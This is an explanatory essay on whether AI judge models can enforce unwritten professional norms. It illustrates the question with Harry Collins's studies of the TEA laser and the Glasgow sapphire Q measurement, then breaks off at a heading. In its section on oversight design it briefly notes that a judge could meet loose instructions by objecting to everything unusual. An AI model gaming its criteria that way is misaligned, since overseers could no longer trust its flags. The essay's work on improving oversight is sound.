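# Can AI oversight catch violations of norms that practitioners never write down?

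## What is an unwritten norm, and what does AI oversight look at?

An unwritten norm is a standard of correct work that practitioners apply to one another but have not put in any rule, checklist or paper. Laboratories, hospitals and workshops all have such norms, and newcomers learn them mostly by working beside people who follow them. AI oversight uses AI models to check the work or conduct of people or other AI systems. An AI checker normally works from written instructions and records of the work, so it is an open question how well it can enforce a standard that nobody wrote down.

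In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins describes a group at Glasgow University that was trying, in the late 1990s, to measure how slowly the ringing of a sapphire crystal dies away. After a morning of runs that all gave the same figure, its members would have been tempted to accept it. Doing so would have broken no written rule, and agreement between repeated runs usually counts in a result's favour. But a visiting Russian physicist who knew the experiment well would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed such a figure. Many faults in the apparatus drain energy from the crystal and very few add any, so matching low readings may only mean that the same fault was present in every run. By his standard, a group that published after one morning's runs would have done the experiment wrong.

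### Knowledge that stays off the page

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, with the slogan that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of a person who can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Tim Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at one time or that they could never tell some of it.

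Collins's 2001 definition is more practical. It defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulas, diagrams or verbal instructions. This covers two very different kinds of knowledge, since the owner of a trade secret could easily write it down, but nobody can write down the ability to speak their native language.

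Collins then listed five kinds. The last column of this table shows where each falls in his later, shorter scheme.

| Kind (2001) | Why it stays off the page | Example | Later scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | A laser-builder answers visitors' questions and volunteers nothing | Relational |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not see what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | Hanging the crystal on a very short thread, which looks like a matter of convenience | Relational |
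| Ostensive | Words and pictures fall short of pointing, showing or feeling | How much grease on the thread is enough | Relational, with a somatic part where touch matters |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without realising that it is important | Builders copy a laser with a short electrical lead, unaware that the length matters | Relational |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking in acceptable sentences | Somatic or collective |

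Except for language, the examples come from Collins's fieldwork among physicists, which began decades earlier. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser.

The later scheme, from Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in that community. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins admits that all his earlier writings had failed to separate the three. He thinks this happened because relational knowledge feels exactly like the other kinds to the person who lacks it until somebody spells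 it out, and because all three occur at once in most real activities.

In that reply, Collins puts only secrets and mismatched saliences under the relational heading. The other placements in the table follow from his definitions, some more firmly than others. In 2001 he had already grouped ostensive knowledge with secrets and mismatched saliences, as things that become obvious once people meet. He also expected much unrecognized knowledge to become explicit as a science matures. Neither ostensive nor unrecognized knowledge has any deep reason for staying tacit.

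The fifth kind has to split. In 2001 Collins noted a dispute about it: reductionists expect physics and chemistry to explain all such abilities one day, while others hold that an ability like language is irreducibly social. By the time of Collins (2007), in *Bicycling on the Moon*, the two sides of that dispute had turned into two types of knowledge with different causes. The bicycle shows what is special about the somatic type. Polanyi had supplied a formula for staying upright. A rider travelling at speed *v* who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius *r* obeys

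*r* ∝ *v*² / α

No one can ride a bicycle by working this out while falling, but a robot with faster reactions might. Somatic knowledge can therefore be expressed in symbols, even if a human rider can't use them. Collins sees no way to do the same for collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might prove him wrong. In his example of a master baker, engineers can mechanise much of what the baker does, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

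### Being unable and being wrong

The baker has both a skill and a norm, which are easy to confuse. Kneading well is a skill, an ability that a person has or lacks. Knowing which loaves to reject means holding a norm, a standard by which a piece of work can be wrong. Collins gives the example of a martial artist, who could win a bout by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. The fighter doesn't lack ability and gets the result, but the move is still wrong because the community decides what counts as fighting well.

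A person can also lack skill without breaching a norm. A novice who puts too little grease on the thread gets a poor reading, and colleagues will call this clumsy without thinking that the novice has breached anything. Stopping the measurement after one morning is different, because carrying on takes no dexterity. The Glasgow group needed to learn that the standard was higher than they had supposed. Some norms of conduct don't depend on skill either. Collins suspected that an etiquette governed visits between the laser laboratories of the 1970s, under which a visitor could take away whatever he remembered but could not take photographs.

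Failing at a task does not by itself violate an unwritten norm. In the early days of that laser, a builder who fitted a long electrical lead would have built a machine that did not work, but he would not have violated a norm, because nobody knew that the length mattered and so nobody could hold him to it. Thornton makes the related point against Collins that the successful short leads came from copying and no one was responding to their length, so it is hard to see who had the knowledge.

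A norm exists only if some people would treat a departure from it as a mistake, which suggests a working test. A piece of work violates an unwritten norm when competent practitioners who looked at it would reject or correct it, would do the same with similar work, and could not cite a written rule as their reason. They don't need to be able to state the norm, but they must be correcting an error rather than expressing a preference for their own way of doing things. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

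Norms that practitioners never write down often come to light only when somebody breaks one. *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner) gives an example from the philosopher's time working under a Chinese head of department. The man would sometimes fall silent in conversation. Turner assumed that he had been unclear and repeated his point more forcefully, and the silence deepened. Turner eventually learned from a travel guide that the man fell silent to show he did not like what he was hearing. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit should say for whom and when. Turner's example supports this recommendation, because the norm he didn't know was already in print.

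### Why nobody can write all the rules

Relational knowledge can be written down a bit at a time, but trying to write down all norms runs into an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which Rouse (2007) sets out clearly in *Practice Theory*. Someone can always find a deviant way of following a rule. A second rule about how to apply the first is open to deviant readings too, and so is a third. If acting on a norm always meant consulting a rule, nobody could ever act on one, yet people do. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that shows itself when people obey the rule or go against it "in actual cases".

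Collins's 1974 laser paper gives an everyday version, also drawn from Wittgenstein, to whom a book by the philosopher Peter Winch had led Collins. To solve an equation, a pupil has to know that the letter *x* usually means the same thing in chalk, ballpoint or print, or spoken aloud, whatever the day of the week or the temperature. But a capital or italic *x* sometimes means something else. The *x* in *x* = 5*y* is the same as the *x* in 5*y* = *x*, but not the same as the *x* in *x* = 5*z*, unless *y* equals *z*. In another sense, the pupil is using *x* in the same way in all three. The longer this list gets, the more it resembles a catalogue of every use of *x* so far, which gives no guidance about the next one. Collins adds that a man can sensibly say Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week.

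Instructions for continuing a number series have the same problem. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 "in the same way" writes 10, 12, 14, 16, but the instruction also permits "who do we appreciate?", as in the cheer. Changing the instruction to "add 2 each time" does not remove the ambiguity, since someone could add a 2 to the end of the last number and write 82, 822, 8222.

Thornton believes that Collins takes too much from this. Wittgenstein also insisted that a doubt can be possible in some circumstances without anybody having it. To regular drivers, for example, a stop sign means stop, and they don't need to interpret it. On that reading, the regress is no reason to distrust written rules among people who share a training. The difficulty comes when the reader of a rule was trained differently. This makes the argument relevant to AI, because a model learns from text and feedback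 rather than from years at a bench.

In the sapphire case, the missing rule might be written as "Do not accept a value until it has survived changes to the set-up." This does not specify how large a change must be, whether a new thread counts or only a new way of clamping it, or after how many days one may stop. The visiting physicist could settle each of these points for a given crystal on a given afternoon. A fuller rule might capture many of his answers, and would be well worth having, but somebody would still have to judge when it applied. The argument does not show that a machine could never make that judgement. We would have to test a model to find out whether it has picked up enough of the background to apply such a rule as a physicist would.

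### The parts of an AI oversight system

In the simplest form of AI oversight, one AI model, called the judge, grades or flags one piece of work. Three things determine what the judge can catch.

What an AI judge can catch depends partly on the material it gets. It may get only the finished report, or it may also get the trace. The trace is the record that work leaves behind, such as code, run logs, notebooks and perhaps video. The difference is large for the sapphire measurement. A report would typically give a value and a short account of the method, so a morning's work could look the same as a week's. A reader who counted the runs in a dated log would see that the measurement stopped early. Analysis code might show that someone had dropped a few readings. Video would show the hands at the clamp, but not how tight the clamp felt. Even a more capable judge can't catch a violation that left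 no mark on the material.

The judge's instructions matter as much. Most often they are a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. A rubric can include only norms that somebody has managed to state, and the judge has no further rubric for how to apply them. The designer can instead provide examples of work that experts accepted and rejected, and leave the judge to find the difference. Or the designer can ask for anything an experienced practitioner would object to, in which case the judge has to supply the norms itself. These looser instructions leave room for unwritten norms. They also make it harder to tell which standard the judge is applying, and a judge could satisfy some of them fairly well by objecting to everything unusual.

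An AI judge may return a score for each criterion, one overall grade, a flag on a particular line, or a written explanation, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. The output format can leave out problems the judge detected. Suppose the judge detects that five runs in one morning is too few for this kind of measurement. If its form has boxes only for sample size and statistical method, the objection may never reach anyone.

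### Detection and diagnosis

Stephen Gourlay's *‘Tacit knowledge’*, a survey of how researchers have applied the term, includes two cases of people who sensed a problem. A lime-kiln operator broke off an interview because something was wrong with the kiln, saying "she doesn't sound right". When the researchers pressed him later, he could not or would not say what sound he had heard. In the other case, a nurse felt that something was wrong with a patient after an operation. The doctor found no cause for alarm in the vital signs, but the patient later died of complications.

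Both people claimed detection, which means recognizing that something is wrong, but neither offered a diagnosis of what was wrong. In oversight, a flag alone is enough to hold a paper back or bring in a human reader, but it does not tell the author what to fix, and it gives someone who has done nothing wrong little to argue with. Diagnosis requires a description of the fault, and unwritten norms do not supply a ready one. A judge could therefore flag the right pieces of work but give the wrong reasons, so tests of a judge should score the flags and the reasons separately.

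Stories like the nurse's are weak evidence that experts detect much, and Gourlay is rightly wary of them. Hospitals have no reason to record the times when a nurse felt uneasy and the patient went home well. To show that the intuition is worth something, we would have to count false alarms as well as hits. We would have to do the same for an AI judge, which is possible even when nobody can name the norm, as long as experts can say which pieces of work were bad.

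Gourlay also speculates that nurses with good intuition may be smelling something, since human breath carries volatile compounds that people can smell, and clinicians have used such odours as clues to illness. Nobody had demonstrated this. If it were true, a judge that received only the patient's chart would need a different input to catch what the nurse noticed, however good its reasoning.

### Doubts about tacit knowledge

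Gourlay's larger complaint is that researchers call too many things tacit knowledge. He found six different uses of the term for individuals alone, and several of them are mistaken. In one example, a factory foreman knew that dust emissions were over the permitted level when he could no longer see the hands of the clock across the shop floor. That is an explicit rule of thumb. In another, researchers asked US army officers for lessons from experience, and the officers apparently gave them without difficulty. At the other extreme, Collins's scientists succeeded without realising which of their habits mattered, which Gourlay calls ignorance. He would keep the term for cases where people's behaviour clearly depended on knowledge they were unaware of having.

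He is right about the foreman, and this is mostly good news for oversight. Practitioners can explain some of their supposedly unwritten expertise when asked, and the clock rule could go into a rubric tomorrow. But as long as nobody asked the foreman, his managers lacked the information he could have given them, and a judge model working from the company's documents would have lacked it too.

Turner's *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) attacks the idea that members of a group share a tacit understanding at all. If they did, the same thing would have to get from one head into another without anybody stating it, and Turner finds no plausible mechanism for that. In Rouse's summary, Turner also argues that similar behaviour does not justify inferring a hidden common source. In the interview with Shove and colleagues, Turner says that people do not have "cookie cutter brains" running one downloaded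 programme. In his view, each person separately builds up habits by dealing with public objects and performances, and these habits produce a rough conformity. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (Turner 2013) applies this argument to Collins, claiming that the evidence for collective knowledge shows only that people interact.

Rouse concedes that theories of practice need substantial revision but still defends the idea of a practice as useful. In his reply, *Explaining Normativity* (2007), Turner asks whether talk of norms adds anything to the ordinary explanation of what people do.

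The working test is whether practitioners would reject a piece of work, and overseers can find that out without settling whether practitioners all have the same thing in their heads. But Turner's objection means that overseers can't assume practitioners will agree. If each physicist has formed their own idea of "enough runs" from a different career, they will agree about a morning's work more often than about a week's. Anyone building a judge would have to measure that agreement before treating one expert's verdict as the field's. If experienced people split evenly over a piece of work, there may be no norm for it to have violated.

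## Why could laboratories not repeat work from published papers alone?

Scientists write the methods section so that a competent stranger could repeat the work. Harry Collins twice followed physicists who were trying to repeat another group's work, first with a new laser and later with sapphire crystals at Glasgow. In both cases, nearly everyone who succeeded had first been in contact with someone who could already do it. A reviewer who sees only the paper has the same written information as the laboratories that failed. Noticing that something is missing is easier than supplying it, but the reviewer can't run the apparatus to see whether it works.

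### A laser that either worked or did not

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. The electric discharge that feeds energy into the gas has to spread evenly, but except at very low pressures it tends to collapse into an arc. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half of that. The laser sent the discharge across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called it the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin had been running one since 1968, but military secrecy had delayed the announcement.

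The machine was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, but the later double discharge laser could take several weeks because its electrodes needed complicated machining.

In the summer of 1971 Collins set out to find every British laboratory that had built a TEA laser or was building one. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. This method can miss laboratories that the others don't know about, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he had already found. His final list had seven laboratories, two run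 by the government and five in university departments. He toured them and interviewed their members at length, and later did the same at five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

Observers could tell whether a laboratory had learned to build a laser, because a laser either produces a beam or doesn't. With other skills, this is often a matter of opinion.

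Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories. In four of the twelve such transfers Collins mapped, someone had gone to work at another laboratory for an extended period. Who learned from whom depended a good deal on personal acquaintance. One North American link existed because a physicist had been best man for someone in another department of the laboratory he wanted to learn from.

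The informant also needed to have built the laser. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

### What the builders were missing

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Visitors learned more, but not everything. One physicist said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

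Publishing more detail would fix that. A later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave scale drawings, instructions for making the cutting tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory decided to build from it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. When Collins wrote, he did not know whether this attempt had worked.

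The laboratory that designed another double discharge laser gave others a set of equations for the curve of its metal electrodes, known as a Rogowski profile, and left them with the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly by hand against templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. The difficulty came from a written specification that was stricter than the real requirement, not from secrecy. A reviewer who checked the banister rail against the equations would have reported a fault where there was none.

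The designers did not know what mattered about other parts. A TEA laser needs a large current to arrive very quickly, and inductance, a property of every wire and coil, slows changes in current. When another laboratory got its laser working, a scientist from Origin saw that the success depended on the inductance of the laser's transformer. People regarded the transformer as quite insignificant at the time, and he said only his previous experience had let him see its importance.

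Builders copied the laser's short capacitor lead without knowing that its length mattered. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe the capacitor as a heavy object about the size of a car battery, joined by a lead to the upper electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead then had to be long, its inductance was high, and the laser did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which made the lead short. For a while there were two traditions, and physicists explained the difference only later.

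Both machines matched the circuit diagram, because a line in a circuit diagram shows a connection but not its length. Collins and Thorne think that whoever first turned the capacitor upside down probably had inductance in mind. If so, that person understood the reason, but it didn't reach the people who copied the frame.

A British group outside Collins's original seven built what seemed to its members to be an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, and they gave up when they could not explain why. Even good lasers were unreliable, and one respondent said that big ones worked perhaps one day in five. A scientist who had helped to develop the double discharge version had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Nobody in that position could have written complete instructions, however willing they were to share.

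### Measuring how long a crystal rings

A laser builder who has missed something finds out, but a mistake in the sapphire measurement can go unnoticed because a badly prepared experiment still produces a plausible number.

Physicists wanted that number for gravitational-wave detectors, which look for tiny ripples in space by bouncing laser light between mirrors. The mirrors' own thermal vibration can hide the signal. In a material that rings with a very pure tone, that vibration stays close to a few frequencies and interferes less. The measure of purity is the quality factor, *Q*. If a crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, the size *A* of its vibration after time *t* is

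*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ exp(−π*f t* / *Q*)

so a crystal with a higher *Q* rings for longer. The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency a *Q* of 4 × 10⁸ means that the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size, and a *Q* of 5 × 10⁷ means that it takes less than five. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which cannot apply to crystals that vibrate this fast.)

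Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting the larger figure for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had all tried to match it, but the smaller figure was roughly the best that anyone else had managed before the summer of 1999.

To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder, about five to ten centimetres long, in a loop of thread around its middle and clamps the ends of the thread above it. The experimenter then puts the crystal in a chamber, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an alternating electric field, and switches the field off. As the vibration dies away, a laser tracks the movement of one end of the crystal, where a dot of aluminium serves as a mirror. The decay takes about 20 minutes to become clear enough to measure in a good crystal, but only a minute or so in a poor one.

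The trouble is that energy leaves by several routes at once. Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues (2015), in *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors*, explain that a measured *Q* reflects the total losses. Because losses add up,

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(thread) + 1/*Q*(clamp) + 1/*Q*(gas) + …

The experimenter wants to measure the first term on the right and has to make all the others too small to matter. Most of what Glasgow learned from its Moscow visitor, whom Collins calls Checkhov, concerned one of those terms.

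Glasgow had been using steel piano wire for the loop. Checkhov brought a very fine Chinese silk thread, which the Russians had found by trial and error to be better than other silks. Tungsten wire could roughly double the *Q* again, but it needed polishing to just the right degree and was much harder to clamp. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, but not so sharply that it cut through.

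The length of the thread mattered because a thread has natural frequencies. If one of them is close to the crystal's, the thread vibrates too and carries energy away. Glasgow had used long threads, like those planned for full-size detectors. Checkhov made his as short as he could, because a short thread's natural frequencies are further apart and less likely to coincide with the crystal's.

Too little grease between thread and crystal makes the thread stick and slip, and too much makes the crystal wobble. A book by the Moscow group, available in English since 1985, recommended a fatty film and gave pork fat as an example. After watching Checkhov, the Glasgow group replaced its laboratory grease with lard. The experimenters greased a thick Italian thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it to leave a faint ring of fat. They then rehung the crystal with the fine Chinese thread lying in that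 ring. Checkhov also greased thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some people had suitable skin, so the Glasgow notebook included entries about "Fred-grease" and "George-grease". When one run gave a slightly low value, a member of the group blamed the grease because the band on the crystal had looked a little thin to him, and said there was "a feel for what's enough".

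Researchers have since quantified some of this craft. In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov hung a sapphire cylinder in Perth from a single loop of wire and varied the wire's length and the grease.

| Wire length | *Q* with clean sapphire | *Q* with a thin layer of grease |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁷ |
| 36.5 mm | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁷ |
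| 37.5 mm | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 38.0 mm | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁷ |

On clean sapphire, a wire two millimetres too short cost a factor of ten. The effect of the grease also depended on the length. A group that happened to have a good length would have seen a modest improvement, and a group with a bad one would have thought grease was the whole secret. The results followed a formula in which the loss through a wire of length *l* is proportional to

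*l* / [1 + ε − cos(4π*f l* / *v*)]

where *v* is the speed of waves in the wire and ε is a small number that depends on friction inside it. When the length is a whole number of half wavelengths, the cosine equals 1, the bottom of the fraction nearly vanishes and the loss becomes very large.

Locke and colleagues cite Braginsky both for this formula and for the importance of the surface under the wire. So a good part of the craft was already in print while Western laboratories were failing, but readers did not know which details to take seriously. For example, the Moscow book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but as Collins remarks, a reader could easily take it for a schematic diagram.

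### Why agreement between runs looked like reliability

"Donald", Collins's name for the leader of the Glasgow group, said that they had learned patience above all from Checkhov, and that they no longer trusted a figure just because a morning's runs agreed on it.

Suppose that the crystal's own *Q* is 4 × 10⁸, and that the thread, the clamp and the remaining gas together cause losses equivalent to a *Q* of 5.7 × 10⁷. The formula for adding losses gives a measured value of 5.0 × 10⁷, and repeated runs with the same thread and clamp give the same value. A crystal with twice the *Q* would raise the reading only to 5.3 × 10⁷. The group would have mostly measured its own thread and clamp, and would have learned almost nothing about sapphire.

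Repeating a measurement protects against errors that change from one run to the next, such as noise in the laser. Those are the errors people worry about in much laboratory work, so they are right to find agreement reassuring. To find an error that stays the same, the experimenter has to change whatever might be causing it. If a new thread raises the reading, the old reading was too low, but if many different changes don't affect it, the crystal itself is probably setting the limit.

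Suppose a reviewer has only a report, which gives a *Q* of 5 × 10⁷ from six closely agreeing runs in a vacuum, with the crystal hanging from a loop of steel wire. The report includes the number of runs, their spread and a description of the apparatus, so a reviewer using an ordinary checklist would find nothing wrong.

A reviewer who knew the literature would also know that Moscow had published a value eight times higher. That would be a good reason to ask questions, but the answers weren't in the report. Western physicists were in this position for years. They could doubt their own technique or Moscow's honesty, or suppose that Moscow had unusual crystals. The Russians apparently let others think that the crystals were unusual and might have come from military work.

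A fuller report that listed the wire and clamp used in every run would have shown that all six runs used one suspension. A reader who understood how losses add could then have raised a specific objection. Slides from LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, include the requirement that measured values reflect the material's own losses and not be "limited by suspension losses". A rubric could include that requirement as written, and a judge model applying it would catch the problem in the morning's work, provided it could see how the runs were made.

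General rules could also mislead a reviewer here. Almost every fault lowers the reading, so the highest reliable value is a better guide to the crystal than the average. Locke and colleagues therefore report their best values. In many other fields, picking the best result from a series is a well-known way to fool yourself, so a reviewer applying a standard rule against selective reporting might flag physicists who were reporting their results properly.

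Counting changes to the set-up can also mislead a reviewer. Between the two visits, the Glasgow group spent three weeks on a piece of Russian sapphire that Checkhov had left behind. They tried 20 different suspensions, with several pressures for each, and never got above about 2 × 10⁷. A reviewer with the log would have seen very thorough work and might have concluded that the Moscow claim was false. When the group wrote to Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them, so their low value may have been about right for that crystal.

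### What the visits added

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and Checkhov came to Glasgow for a week soon afterwards. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. But after a few days in Russia the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results, and they kept believing them through later failures, including one with the wrong crystal. Checkhov returned in 1999 with another sample. In mid-June, after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, he and the Glasgow group measured a *Q* above 10⁸, the first in the West.

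They got a similar value from sapphire grown in America, so special Russian crystals could not explain the result. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Sneddon's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (2001), reports 2.59 × 10⁸ for one sample, the highest value measured outside Russia at the time. Sapphire still did not become the standard mirror material. Mitrofanov and colleagues explain that it expands too much with heat for detectors at room temperature, though the Japanese detector KAGRA uses it cold.

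Collins concludes that trust in a result not only follows replication, as people usually say, but also comes before it. In this case, other scientists would have stopped trying to repeat the result if they had not already trusted it. A physicist similarly told him that helium–neon lasers take so much patience to line up that nobody would believe they worked without already knowing it.

The group failed repeatedly, heard afterwards that it had been given the wrong sample, and still did not lose faith. Collins points out that in research on the paranormal, people would treat such a sequence almost as a disproof. The sapphire claim deserved more patience, since it broke no known law and mistakes in this measurement tend to make the result worse. Still, we should be careful with Donald's account, because the measurement had already succeeded when he told Collins it was clear that everything Checkhov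 said "would turn out to be right". Another group may well have trusted a visitor just as firmly and been wrong, and nobody would cite that case as an example of successful learning.

Donald had better evidence of Checkhov's knowledge than a good impression of him. Checkhov would say that a change would make the reading worse, and when they made the change, it did. These predictions tested his knowledge whether or not Donald liked him. If somebody wrote down such predictions before each run, a reviewer who had never met Checkhov could count how many came true.

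### Which record would have shown the problem

Collins himself classified most of the sapphire episodes by kind of tacit knowledge. The laser entries below are inferences from his descriptions, because he wrote the laser paper long before he distinguished the five kinds. The entry for stopping early is also an inference from what he describes.

| Episode | Kind | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
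| Authors of laser articles keep details back | Concealed | A fuller text |
| Electrodes need only a rough shape | Unrecognized | A visit to a second laboratory, or a comparison of several laboratories' records |
| The transformer's inductance matters | Unrecognized | A visit from someone with the right experience |
| The capacitor's lead must be short | Unrecognized, at least by those who copied it | A fuller text with a photograph, or a visit |
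| An exact copy of a laser fails | Unknown | Nobody found out |
| A very short thread works best | Concealed or mismatched salience | A fuller text that gives the length |
| A rough vacuum will do for trial runs | Concealed or mismatched salience | The trace, if it includes pressures |
| The choice of thread and the polish on tungsten | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized | A fuller text for the thread, a visit for the polish |
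| How much care the clamp needs | Mainly ostensive | A visit |
| How much grease to use | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized | A visit, with some help from a fuller text |
| Stopping when the runs agree | Mismatched salience | The trace, read by someone who knows how losses add |
| Glasgow receives a poor crystal | None, since this was a slip | The trace, in Moscow |

The published text by itself exposed very little. It did show that Moscow and the West disagreed, which amounts to detection without a diagnosis.

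A fuller text would have helped in about half the cases, but writing one would have been harder than it looks from the table. We now know that the article should have given the length of the lead. At the time, a writer would have had to pick it from a very long list of things that might matter, including the colour of the bench. Collins and Thorne add that a developing science keeps producing more knowledge of this sort, so some will always be missing from published papers.

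Most of these episodes involve people who did not know how to do something. If a violation is work that competent colleagues would reject, only stopping early clearly violates an unwritten norm. Holding details back might be another violation, though so many laser-builders did it that the norm may have been to withhold them. Stopping early is also one of the few episodes that can be detected from ordinary records, which is encouraging for oversight. A reviewer doesn't need to feel the clamp to see from those records that six runs used the same wire.

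The electrodes suggest that comparing records from several laboratories could also show which requirements are unnecessary. Someone with the notes of three laboratories could have seen that precise machining, filing and banister rail all worked, so the tight tolerances were not needed. No single laboratory's notes would have revealed this. The British laboratories regarded each other as competitors and did not make the comparison. Collins once told one laboratory about another's progress, and it made no attempt to contact the other laboratory.

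### Saying how hard it was

Collins proposed that scientists make a small change to their papers by reporting how difficult the work was as well as what they did. He calls this a second order measure of skill, an idea he had developed earlier with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. In his invented example, a group reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven two-hour runs, with a range from one to 13.

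Reporting how long a technique took to learn tells other laboratories how long to persevere. A person who believed that anyone could learn to ride a bicycle in a minute would fall off a few times and decide that bicycles were a hoax. Reporting how hard the technique remains once learned matters just as much. Cycling becomes easy, but Collins compares the sapphire measurement to golf, which stays difficult.

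Such a statement would also help reviewers. If the Moscow papers had included one, a reader could have compared it with a rival measurement made in a morning and asked why that measurement had gone so quickly. An AI judge could make the same comparison from a written criterion, without its own sense of how much patience work in this field requires.

The proposal has some obvious weaknesses. A large number of runs may mean that the experiment is hard or that the group is clumsy. If reviewers began to reward long efforts, authors would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. The figures also don't show what to change between runs. Collins did not test the proposal, and he admits that under present conventions a list of difficulties would look like weakness. Mitrofanov and colleagues, writing about 14 years later, give 3 × 10⁸ as the record *Q* for sapphire at room temperature. They use one sentence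 to describe how the crystal was hung, by a loop of silk thread around its middle, and do not mention how many attempts it took.

### How far the two cases go

The same sociologist, Collins, did both studies, which cover a small number of laboratories and rest mostly on what physicists told him. He says he chose the laser because it suited his argument. The field was new, so nobody had picked up the necessary habits as a student, and the work was experimental, so differences between laboratories were easy to see. He expected the same to hold for established and theoretical fields, but the laser study does not show this.

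Nobody tested written sources under controlled conditions either. A laboratory that can telephone someone who has built the laser will probably do so, and then it is no longer working from text alone. Deliberate withholding also makes the result harder to interpret, because if authors left things out on purpose, their readers' failure is poor evidence that the knowledge could not be written down. The electrodes and the transformer are better evidence, because in those cases the people giving the information were themselves mistaken about what mattered.

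Collins also concedes that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser, perhaps without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the double discharge version. In the sapphire case, an Australian group reported briefly in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire. So contact with an expert was not necessary, although it seems to have saved a lot of time.

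*A little knowledge*, a 2014 *Nature* editorial, calls the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot". It reports James Revill and Catherine Jefferson's argument that better communications in the life sciences are making tacit knowledge explicit and removing barriers, including barriers to making biological weapons. It treats deliberate withholding and short methods sections as easier problems than details that neither teacher nor pupil realised were important. Its main example of such a detail is the greasy thread.

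According to the editorial, Western physicists struggled for years with lubricants until they realised that a Russian was running the thread behind his ear, and then they got similar results. This account leaves out too much. Collins reports that Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably, and Donald put patience first. The editorial also uses the ear trick as an example of knowledge that, by its definition, cannot pass through written or verbal instruction. The right amount of grease is a better example, because one sentence in *Nature* was enough to pass on the trick.

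The editorial also mentions the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which requires scientists to film their techniques. A film would have shown the short thread, the upside-down capacitor and the ear. To show Checkhov's patience, someone would have had to film for days, and the viewer would have had to understand why he was still not satisfied.

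## How do gravitational-wave physicists decide which claims to disbelieve?

The Glasgow group kept believing Moscow's sapphire figures through a string of failures, but physicists in the same field rejected a claim by Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland. In 1969 Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups looked and found nothing, and by about 1975 almost nobody believed him, though he defended the claim until he died in 2000. The physicists who rejected his claim had to judge whether someone else had done an experiment well, which is closer to a reviewer's job than building a laser is.

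### Weber's bars

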